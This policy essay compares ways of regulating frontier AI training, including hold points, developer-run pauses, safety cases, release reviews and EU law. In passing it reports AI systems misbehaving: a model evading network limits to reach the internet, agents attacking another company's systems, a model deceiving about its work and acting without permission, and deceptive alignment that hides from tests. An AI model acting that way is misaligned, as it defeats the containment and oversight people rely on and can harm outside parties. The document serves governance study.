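None of the four makes training wait at every checkpoint until a public body agrees, so the strongest version of staged approval has to combine them. It would take the forecasts from the aircraft model, the reserved compute and public inspectors from the threshold rules, and perhaps the common calendar. It would also add a few points where training stops until the regulator approves the next stage.

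### The argument and where its rivals leave it

The argument for this combination has five premises:

1. Before training, nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do.
2. A model can cause serious harm before its release.
3. Tests during the run provide better evidence than forecasts made before it.
4. Stopping a run early costs less than recalling a finished model.
5. The developer should not make the decision alone, because it gains from continuing.

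The first four support testing in stages but do not establish who should act on the results. The case for a public body depends on the fifth.

The least controversial premise is that capabilities are uncertain. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that people often learn what a system can do only after training, or even after release. *Certified Safe* stresses abilities that seem to jump as models grow, though it notes that some researchers attribute the jumps to how the tests are scored. Staged approval doesn't depend on dramatic jumps, but it does need moderately accurate forecasts. Checkpoints would be redundant if forecasts were perfect, but a missed forecast is only meaningful if forecasts are usually somewhat reliable.

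*Certified Safe* identifies theft of the weights as the main harm before release. A thief gets roughly what the developer spent hundreds of millions of dollars to build, without the developer's safeguards, and can do so before any customer has seen the model. Carpenter and Ezell contrast this with medicine, where a failed drug sits on a shelf with little risk that anyone will seize and use it. A model can do damage even if its developer never sells it. Internal use is also a danger, as the incidents of July 2026 showed. Supporters of a single review before release have to deny that these harms justify interrupting training, perhaps by arguing that tight security and limits on internal use would prevent most of them. *Certified Safe* allows that the law might at first require approval only before marketing, and add approval before training once models become likelier targets for thieves.

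Supporters of fixed limits or a pause argue that tests during a training run don't provide good enough evidence. Drug regulation offers some support for staged approval on this point. According to Carpenter and Ezell, the FDA now approves most or all new drugs in some fields on "surrogate endpoints", early measurements that stand in for what patients care about, as a shrinking tumour does for longer life. A checkpoint score would similarly stand in for the abilities of the finished model. But a surrogate is useful only to the extent that it predicts the real outcome. Drug researchers can study that link in thousands of patients, while a regulator would have far fewer frontier models to learn from.

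Avin also concedes that his design does not address deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well under training and testing while pursuing other aims, if it emerges without warning between two steps. This helps the supporters of fixed limits, because extra checkpoints give no protection if the tests at each one miss the same problem.

*Certified Safe* illustrates why it is better to stop a dangerous product early than to recall it later. In 1937 the American company S.E. Massengill sold a liquid form of a common drug after checking its taste, appearance and smell. It contained a poison used as antifreeze. The FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover the stock, but more than 100 people died. The next year, Congress passed a law requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling new drugs. A recall of AI weights could go worse than a recall of bottles,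 because inspectors cannot be sure they have found every copy of a file.

The savings in compute alone are a weaker argument. If the example run stops for good at day 30, the developer saves $360 million, but a ten-day hold with idle machines costs $60 million whether or not the run continues. The hold would save money on average only if it ended more than one run in six. A three-day hold would have to end more than one in 20. Few people expect a regulator to reject that many runs, so the case for approval has to rest on the harm that stopping a run prevents.

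Supporters of developer-run gates can accept every claim about uncertainty, harm and evidence and still think the company should decide, because it understands its model best. *Certified Safe* argues against this that competition rewards companies for skimping on tests and that the public would bear most of the damage. It cites a 2024 Washington Post report that OpenAI had pressed its safety team to hurry its tests to meet a launch date. Carpenter and Ezell add a general point from the theory of approval regulation, that a regulator usually wants more evidence before a launch than the company does.

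Developers could still give a public body misleading evidence. *Certified Safe* cites Volkswagen, which fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that cut emissions during laboratory tests but not on the road. Regulators learned of the devices in 2015, when an employee told them against his supervisors' instructions. Volkswagen already had to pass a public regulator's mandatory tests. For AI, *Certified Safe* proposes that officials watch some of the developer's experiments, repeat others without saying beforehand which ones, and protect employees who report cheating.

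### Do the conditions for approval hold?

According to Carpenter and Ezell, approval regulation needs an identifiable product, identifiable companies, measurable risks, little scope for secret development, testing that the regulator can observe, and an industry and surrounding institutions that make oversight manageable.

Frontier training meets the conditions about companies and secrecy fairly well. Belfield expects international governance to deal with only five to ten large companies. Carpenter and Ezell think large runs use so much computing power that the firms supplying it may be able to detect them, and *Certified Safe* rates secret training as a "shallow" problem, one that existing ideas could solve. This may not last, because better methods could bring dangerous training runs within reach of developers nobody is watching. *Certified Safe* notes that on a common test of knowledge,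 a 7-billion-parameter model from late 2023 beat the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion. Runs in countries with looser rules are already a problem, which is why Carpenter and Ezell consider international coordination more important for AI than for drugs.

A regulator's ability to check that tests have taken place depends on how much access the law gives it. Even the FDA struggles with this. Five years after it approved a group of new drugs in 2008, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised, according to figures from Moore and Furberg that Carpenter and Ezell cite. Those studies came after approval, when the FDA had already given up its strongest leverage. At a hold point, the company cannot put off a test if training stays stopped until the results arrive.

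The institutions needed to support staged approval are underdeveloped. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and regulators receive hundreds of measurements from each bank every quarter. AI has no comparable workforce of examiners, and Carpenter and Ezell note that developers' records of their own tests are often incomplete.

The condition about tests is the least well met. The FAA, for example, requires that a two-engine aircraft be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 percent once it is 400 feet above the take-off surface. Nobody can write an equally exact rule for a model's ability to help with a cyberattack or deceive its testers. Human testers also tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare them to the officials who ran stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis without considering a severe enough fall in house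 prices.

*Certified Safe* reaches a similar view of its own plan. It grades 12 practical challenges and calls five of them "deep", meaning that approval would need a lot more work to succeed. Three of these are writing a complete list of safety requirements, proving that a model meets them, and stopping developers from secretly using unapproved models. The other two are the declining reliability of compute thresholds and the risk that regulation causes the United States to lose its lead.

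These problems weaken the case for hold points less than the case for a licence that certifies a model as safe. To let a run continue for another 30 days, a reviewing body has to judge whether the current precautions are good enough for what the model is likely to become by the next hold. This is a narrower task than proving that the finished model will be harmless, but it still requires tests that can detect the abilities that matter.

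Carpenter and Ezell (2024) thought that the conditions might not yet exist but that regulators could help create them. American drug law took decades to develop. A 1906 law let the government remove bad drugs from the market, review before sale followed in the 1930s, and from 1962 companies had to prove that their drugs worked. Carpenter and Ezell also saw a danger in learning this way, because each reform followed failures that society survived, but the worst AI failures might not allow a second attempt.

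### How notification could grow into approval

Belfield describes how governments could build up to such powers gradually. A government would first require companies to give notice of large training runs. As the risks grow, it would also ask for a risk assessment, perhaps a safety case, which is a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. Eventually companies would need approval before starting a run, as they would for a rocket launch or certain dangerous biological experiments. Meanwhile, companies would share their own test results, then independent bodies would run the tests, and eventually regulators would decide on release. He adds that evaluators could test models during training to find threats earlier.

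A government with the power both to approve training runs and to test models during them could make a run's continuation depend on those tests, with few new rules or institutions, though Belfield does not propose this. He expects risk assessment to add little burden because companies already plan and assess large runs. That is plausible for an application for approval, but it leaves out the burden of waiting in the middle of a run.

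Control over chips would let governments enforce the approval requirement. A government could allow only companies that accept oversight to assemble the huge clusters that frontier training requires. A parallel international agreement would bar countries without an approved system of regulation from importing advanced chips.

Belfield proposes that an international agency develop in five phases. National AI safety institutes would test new models, then share their methods and data. Governments would agree on common standards at their AI summits. Monitoring would begin with simple comparisons between what companies promised and what they did, then move on to trial inspections of data centres. Belfield's model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors.

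Belfield's proposed agency would set standards, monitor compliance and share the benefits of AI, while national regulators approved the training runs. An international body that cleared hold points itself would need considerably more power, and Belfield warns that even his version could take years or decades to build. His proposal also depends on frontier training continuing to need vast, visible data centres. He accepts that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would greatly weaken the case for it.

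## The case for gates run by the developers, with outside evaluators

The main attraction of letting developers run the gates is that an AI company can stop one of its own training runs the same day it decides to, while Belfield expects even a limited international agency to take years or decades to build. The company decides where training should stop for a safety review, tests the model there and judges the results itself. Outside evaluators observe the process and report whether the company followed its rules.

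Developers also know their runs better than anyone else. Their engineers chose the data, wrote the code and see the logs as they come in, so they are likely to notice first when a model starts behaving oddly. An official who arrives at a checkpoint would need time to learn what the engineers already know. However, developers also have the most to gain from continuing a run.

Embedded evaluators are supposed to make up for this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. His first step was for every frontier developer to give a team of outsiders permanent, employee-like access. The team would check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether the company follows the practices it claims to, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace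 AI development*. It would look at training methods as well as finished models and report what it found, but the company would still make the decisions.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's conduct since the summer of 2026 is the fullest example so far. In July, its agents attacked Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation. In August, OpenAI found early evidence that Astra, a model then in development, might have reached the level of hacking ability that the company's rules call Critical.

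Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, while it strengthened its research systems, attacked them to find weaknesses and expanded its monitoring. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run for longer, first using smaller runs to see how models behaved, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment, meaning that a model does what people intend. OpenAI let the large run go ahead on 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026).

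That wait is the closest any company has come to a hold point. Reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model, so OpenAI was holding the run between two stages of training until it had more evidence. The smaller runs served a similar purpose to the pilot model in Avin's design. But OpenAI decided how much evidence it needed, collected it and judged it, and nobody outside the company had to agree.

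A second pause followed in September, after a model in training got around network restrictions and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of a post the company published in November. OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can cut off a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. The cutoff is part of the shared system that runs the models, so research teams do not have to build their own.

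The same month, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems told the Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and had not done, pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when this might be unsafe. The blogger thezvi quotes the interview in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* and adds that OpenAI hopes to do more reinforcement learning on the same base model. Under a staged licence, this would count as rolling back to an earlier checkpoint.

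OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, treated the decision as normal because the model would not have been good for users. The decision is weaker evidence for developer-run gates than it first appears, because safety and commercial interest favored the same choice. A developer would find it harder to hold back a dangerous model that customers would love.

### Safety cases, vetoes and stage reviews

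On 29 September, OpenAI published guidelines that would make these improvised stops routine. A company would have to write a safety case before starting a frontier reinforcement-learning run. Safety-critical industries have long used such cases to justify deploying a system, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

Several senior managers would review the safety case, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each would have a veto, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers in charge of the run would be accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and both would count in their performance reviews.

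Suppose each of three reviewers can veto a run and would spot a dangerous one 60 percent of the time. If they make their mistakes independently, at least one of them would object to about 94 percent of dangerous runs (1 − 0.4³). If each also wrongly objects to 5 percent of safe runs, together they would block about 14 percent of safe runs. But these reviewers read the same document, prepared by the same company, and work to the same launch date. If they always make the same mistakes, three vetoes catch 60 percent of dangerous runs, no more than one would. An outside reviewer with a veto might therefore add more than a fourth executive would.

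Under the guidelines, a training run should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. This is the opposite of the FDA's default for drug trials, which may begin if the agency does not respond within 30 days. Companies should track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level at which this blocks further progress. This amounts to a hold triggered by a capability. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should use checkpoints from frontier runs to attack their own sandboxes, the closed environments that contain a model, after analysing whether this is safe.

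Developers often use one model to write training data for another, or to grade its answers. OpenAI also wants companies to be able to trace every such use of a model that turns out to be misaligned and undo the effects. Without that record, holding one run or rolling it back to an earlier checkpoint could leave the misaligned model's influence in several other models.

OpenAI describes the safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they would not require a safety case for a hold at 10^26 operations in the example run if the developer was still pretraining the model then.

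OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes the later stages. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it cannot yet be sure the model is aligned. It also trains frontier models without live internet access. As the model gains wider access, the company relies more on alignment and on controls around the model.

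This resembles the company's internal reviews at Hinkley Point C, which came before ONR's decision. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, which "may" review decisions. Under the company's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, the group makes recommendations and the leadership can reject them. A committee of the OpenAI foundation's board oversees the decisions. Google's plan also leaves approval to its own governance bodies, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison on the forum LessWrong. None of these arrangements ends with a decision by an outside regulator like ONR.

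### Anthropic's delay and the waiting period

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had "delayed the pretraining of our next model". The company postponed the start of a run planned for November, and January is now the earliest date. Some accounts make this sound like a halt to a run already under way. StanislavKrym (2026), who quotes Amodei's words, shared the news under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, and Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) describes the decision as both a postponement and a pause.

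Amodei writes that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company is also moving more than 100 technical staff from teams working on pretraining, reinforcement learning and running the models to alignment and related work. Exame reports that smaller-scale research continues and that Anthropic may extend the delay.

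Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He had argued in September that slowing down by a year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gaining one year would take almost nine six-week delays, and a company acting alone can probably manage only one or two. His essays therefore suggest that unilateral action will fall well short of what he thinks the problem needs.

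The essay also announces a trial in which Anthropic, after it finishes training a frontier model, will wait 14 days before using the model in research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. He worries about recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps to build a better one, faster than people can follow. In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*, Gupta quotes him comparing the wait to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the chain reaction.

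The wait would limit how many generations of models can build on one another in a year, however quickly each one works. With a wait of w days, the maximum is 365/w:

| Wait | Most generations in a year |
|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's trial) | 26 |
| 60 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 4 |

Developers currently take months over each generation, so a 14-day wait would hardly slow them, though it would matter if automation cut the process to weeks. A waiting period gives evaluators time to find a problem but no power to act on it, because the period expires automatically. It also starts only when training ends, so it does nothing about a model that becomes dangerous halfway through a run.

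Amodei's other proposals would take some decisions away from the company. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would carry out mandatory tests, and companies would have to assess the risks of training and internal use as well as release. The law would also allow training or deployment to be blocked when a model's abilities pass certain limits and its safeguards haven't improved to match, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report.

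This brings Amodei close to the supporters of public approval, but they still differ on the default. Under staged approval, a run waits until the authority agrees, while Amodei's rule appears to let it continue unless the safeguards have fallen behind. How often an authority would step in depends on where the law sets the limits. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports on a confidential draft bill from Anthropic that Politico obtained in October. The bill would have blocked a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The faults that led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra might not have met that test.

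### Shared limits on capability

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. They want to limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and to adjust the limits as safety methods improve. Before its models passed each set level, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. At the first level, the main question would be whether people can still monitor the models effectively, since OpenAI has found that this gets harder as models improve.

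These levels would work as capability-triggered holds if someone could measure them. Altman and Brockman suggest using perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N )

Here p₁ to p_N are the probabilities the model gave to each of the N tokens that actually came next. Lower perplexity is better. If the model gave three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the perplexity is 4, the same as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

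Perplexity is a natural choice for tests during pretraining, because developers can calculate it with little compute at any checkpoint and it usually changes smoothly. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Developers now train much of that reasoning through reinforcement learning, the stage that OpenAI paused in August. A limit based on perplexity alone could therefore miss much of the progress in the stage that worried the company most. Outsiders also cannot verify the perplexity figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

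The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. An industry body might do some of the work. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. Common standards would address a complaint from Altman and Brockman, who say OpenAI's own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage while it did not know whether other companies applied comparable standards.

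An older proposal, *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), deals with this more directly. A developer whose model fails a set of safety tests would pause certain work. If the tests had uncovered dangerous capabilities, other developers would be told and would pause related work too. They would all resume only once they had reached certain safety thresholds. In 2026 OpenAI paused its own work in this way, but no rule required its rivals to do the same.

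Companies may not be able to agree on such a rule by themselves. Amodei warned in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. In July 2026, 1,386 people who worked at frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes intense pressure on each company not to slow down alone. They also asked the American government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development.

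### What outsiders could check

The pauses of 2026 are good evidence that holds lasting days or weeks are feasible. OpenAI twice stopped important training and resumed it, and it delayed its largest planned run while it gathered evidence. Both OpenAI and Anthropic stayed competitive. Anthropic released new frontier models in November, the month it had planned to begin its next pretraining run, and its shares rose on the day Amodei announced the delay. Gupta puts the rise at about 9 percent, and *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report, puts it at 5 percent. Investors evidently did not panic, but one day's trading soon after a company's stock market debut is weak evidence of what a delay costs.

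There is less evidence for holds in the middle of pretraining. Anthropic's delay came before its run, and OpenAI's August pauses concerned reinforcement learning. OpenAI's pauses came after something had gone wrong or Astra had raised an alarm, while a planned gate is supposed to catch trouble earlier. The rules OpenAI had in July did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face.

Almost everything the public knows about the pauses comes from the companies. An outsider could not confirm that OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, that it covered every copy of the models, or that the company had met a sensible standard before resuming. The August pause applied only to "deployment-focused" reinforcement learning, and outsiders could not see what other training continued. Embedded evaluators could answer such questions, although thezvi reports that companies have so far given them less access than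 employees have.

Speed is the strongest argument for leaving gates to the developers, but it applies only to the decision to pause. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of spotting a problem, and expects staff to pause the work if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. No public body could match that. Deciding when to resume takes longer, and in September it took OpenAI 11 days. ONR needed only weeks to approve moving the reactor vessel because it had followed the work from the start. A reviewing body with people inside the company could leave emergency stops to the developer and decide itself when work restarts.

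### Rules that companies can rewrite

The early company policies that METR compared set conditions for halting development if safeguards proved inadequate. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a pledge to pause. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped the pledge. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

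This undermines a company's promise where it matters most. A developer with a long lead can easily wait, but one in a close race is under pressure to continue, and the new policy releases it from the duty to stop. Amodei describes close races as the normal state of the industry. Anthropic still delayed its next model in November, so its leaders were evidently willing to wait without the old pledge. Their successors, or the same leaders facing a stronger rival, might decide differently.

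OpenAI has kept similar flexibility. Its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level, but The Decoder reports that the company may adjust its requirements if, for example, another developer releases a high-risk model. In August 2026, OpenAI began rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The changes OpenAI described at the time made the rules stricter, but a company with this flexibility could also loosen its rules within weeks.

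Amodei warns that the public should not trust big technology companies to regulate themselves (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). He also argues that a single company abandoning its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk.

One compromise would let each company design its own gates but make it legally answerable for keeping to them. Existing law gives companies some experience of this, though thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with a California law, SB 53, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document for the Californian and European rules, applies to models it has deployed externally and, for some risks, internally, so it doesn't cover a model in training until OpenAI puts the model to use. To make OpenAI's training gates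 binding, a law would have to cover the training run itself and require someone else's consent before the company could weaken the gates.

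## The case for a single review before public release

A law could leave training to developers but have someone else decide whether a finished model may go on sale. Sexton (2026) proposes this for the United States in *Check Before Launch*, written for Third Way, a Washington think tank. He compares it with the checks that cars and medicines go through before they reach the public.

Third Way's plan would require developers to submit each frontier model for an independent evaluation and would bar the release of any model that failed. Defenders of critical infrastructure would get access before everyone else. Any decision to block a model would have a time limit and be as reversible as possible.

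Sexton suggests two possible reviewers. One is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that already tests AI models when developers volunteer, but the White House could interfere with its decisions. The other is private auditors licensed by the government, who would be further from politics but would be paid by the companies they check.

Third Way also wants evaluations throughout development, so its reviewers might see a model long before it is finished, but the only binding decision comes at release. By contrast, under the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, an auditor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend or restrict the model even during development. Sexton objects that the bill never requires anyone to decide before launch whether to block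 a model.

### Thirty days under Executive Order 14409

The American government already has a weaker version of this review under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, an earlier draft gave the government 90 days with each model, but the White House postponed the signing over worries about competitiveness and cut the period to 30 days.

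The order tells the National Security Agency (NSA) to develop a classified test of hacking ability and decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may ask whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, they may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners", whom the government helps choose. All of this is voluntary, and the order explicitly does not authorize compulsory licensing of the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of models.

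Taft describes the review as coming before public release, but under the order's wording it comes before the trusted partners get the model. A review that started only at public release would have missed Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability that Anthropic gave to selected companies in April 2026 but withheld from the public.

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the scheme voluntary in form but notes how much administrative structure it creates. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, describes the scheme's first two months as informal government pressure that companies probably found easier to accept than to resist. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks before releasing it more widely. About 100 organisations had early access to such models, and nobody had published how the government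 chose those organisations. The White House said it would keep the framework secret.

### Reasons to leave training alone

A finished model can be tested as customers will use it, with its final training, tools and safeguards in place. Some dangers exist only at that point. For example, Anthropic's models were suspended in June 2026 after the discovery of a jailbreak, a way around the guardrails. A checkpoint from the middle of pretraining has no guardrails to test. De Mooy also points out that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can change what a model can do with little compute. A favourable result at 10^26 operations may therefore be out of date by the time the model goes on sale. Any system of approval needs a test at the end, so supporters of staged approval have to show that the earlier tests add enough to justify running them.

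A single review also needs fewer officials. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, counts roughly five frontier developers. Suppose each releases two models a year and each review occupies one team for 30 days:

| What the agency reviews | Team-days a year |
|---|---|
| 10 finished models, 30 days each | 300 |
| The same models, plus three ten-day holds in each of their runs | 600 |
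| As above, plus the same holds in 20 large runs that never lead to a release | 1,200 |

CAISI would struggle even with the first row. Sexton puts its budget at $15 million, which would pay for two and a half days of the example run, and asks Congress for at least $100 million a year. Khan expects the money to go mostly on scarce experts and classified computer systems, since running tests takes far less compute than training. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's Code of Practice assumed that it would cover only 5 to 15 companies, but still called for 100 staff in the European Commission's AI safety unit.

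Developers also run many experiments that produce nothing useful, and an agency could not monitor them all. A compute threshold answers much of this objection, because a hold at 10^26 operations would not apply to small experiments. But De Mooy's point about low-compute post-training applies here too. A regulator that watches only large runs will miss some important changes, and to catch them all it would have to supervise ordinary research.

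The last argument is about concentrated power. *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, an April 2026 essay by Ball, argues against licensing AI the way the FDA licenses drugs. Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, calls licensing "too deep a concentration of power over too fundamental and diffuse a technology". He doubts that one body could cover all the risks of such a general technology, and he expects both the industry and its opponents to put political pressure on the licensing body.

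Hold points would make this worse in one respect, because an agency that controls training decides what companies may try to build as well as what they may sell, and has several chances in each run to favour one company over another. However, Ball's objection also counts against Third Way's plan, because the FDA's strongest power is its final decision on approval. He would rather have government specialists test for national-security risks and private organisations check companies' safety claims and security procedures. Inspectors would then have more access inside the companies than in a review at release, but less power.

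Limiting what the review covers would reduce both of Ball's worries. The executive order limits testing to hacking ability, but such a narrow test can miss other serious faults. For example, it might not have revealed why GPT-6.1 Astra was unfit for release.

### Harm before the review

A review at release cannot prevent harm that happens earlier. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a legal memorandum from the testing organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public. A release review would not have limited what the company did with the model during that time.

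In 2026, models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems, which makes it hard to treat such harm as hypothetical. The review itself also carries a risk, because to measure how well a finished model can hack, an agency has to run the kind of test that went wrong. It would need containment at least as good as the developer's.

Supporters of a single review could respond by moving it to the end of training, before staff get the model, so that it covers internal use as well as release. But the model might not yet have its final safeguards, so evaluators would lose part of the advantage of testing a finished product. Supporters could instead keep the review at release and add security rules for testing and internal use, which would not require interrupting training.

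Neither change addresses harm during training, such as theft of the weights or OpenAI's September incident. Preventing such harm requires some controls during training, but better containment and security might be enough, without making developers get a regulator's permission to continue.

### When the agency runs out of time

The rules for a review also have to specify what happens if the agency is late. Khan criticizes a blueprint that OpenAI published in June 2026, not the executive order or Third Way's plan. The blueprint would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before public release, once CAISI had the necessary expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a model, and if it missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

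Khan concludes that this gate binds only as far as CAISI's capacity allows, because some models are released untested when too many arrive at once. Even a completed review would amount to "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". A red team is a group that attacks a system to find its faults. The developer would have to publish the findings and would remain liable for severe harm, but Khan points out that liability does not undo a catastrophe.

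Anthropic's June framework, as Khan describes it, would let the government block or reverse a deployment. The four American designs differ as follows:

| Design | Is the review compulsory? | Can the reviewer block release? | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | No | No | Up to 30 days |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Yes, once CAISI is ready | No | Set by law; the developer may then release |
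| Third Way's plan | Yes | Yes | Required, but length not given |
| Anthropic's framework | Yes | Yes | Not given in Khan's account |

Khan's criticism about capacity applies to hold points, though its effect depends on the default. The other half of the criticism does not apply, because a stage that the authority cannot refuse to clear is a witness point rather than a hold point.

Suppose three runs the size of the example run reach a hold in the same week, and the agency has one team that needs ten days to review each. If the law clears every run automatically after ten days, one gets a review and two continue without any. If the runs have to wait, the second idles for an extra 10 days and the third for an extra 20. At $6 million a day, the extra waiting costs $180 million, well above the annual budget that Third Way wants for CAISI. Under that pressure, officials may start approving checkpoints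 after a quick look, and runs would again continue without a proper review, but the lapse would be harder to see.

Automatic clearance is less dangerous at an early hold than at release, because the agency can still intervene at the next hold and the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint. Once the weights are public, the agency has no later hold at which to intervene. But returning to an earlier checkpoint will not help if someone steals the weights or the model escapes its containment between two holds.

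Khan suggests replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension. De Mooy would instead set a maximum period and let the developer release the model when it expires, unless the government invokes a specific legal power and states its reasons. She is concerned that officials could otherwise hold a model indefinitely without explaining why.

Both proposals would allow extra time for a stated purpose, but they differ on who bears the risk when the agency fails to act. At a hold point, one short extension with published reasons would address most of De Mooy's concern. The law would still need a default for when the extension runs out, and Khan's argument for holding the model back is strongest where the next step cannot be undone.

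### What EU law covers before release

European law focuses largely on the moment a model reaches the market. Stijn Huijts, of the law firm Geradin Partners, argues that the EU's AI Act generally excludes internal research models and pre-market testing, so it may not cover accidents in a test environment.

The Act's text supports much of this. It exempts research, testing and development on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A training run that ended without anyone putting the model to use would probably fall entirely outside the Act.

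Internal use is harder to classify, and Pistillo calls the Act's coverage of it an open question. Under the Act, a company can put an AI system into service by supplying it for its own use in the Union. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model built into such a system normally counts as being on the market. There is an exception for purely internal processes, but it does not cover models with systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk starting at 10^25 training operations, and the example run uses about 31 times that many.

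The example model could therefore come under the Act on the day staff begin using it in a working system, months before any customer does. A separate exemption covers models developed and used solely for scientific research, but Pistillo reads it narrowly, and it would not cover a model that the company also plans to sell. A developer whose staff use the model only in California would have a better defence, because the definition refers to use in the Union.

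The Code of Practice fills part of the gap for commercial models. Companies that sign it must carry out a full risk assessment at least before placing a model on the market, in addition to the lighter evaluations during development. They must also send the Commission's AI Office a report beforehand, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Huijts's description is therefore too broad for a signatory's commercial model, though it is about right for one that stays in research. The lighter evaluations can be automated, and the developer can continue training without waiting for the AI Office to accept the results.

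Until August 2026 the Commission depended largely on the companies' goodwill. By May it had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos without getting to test the model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily told the Commission about the summer's testing incidents.

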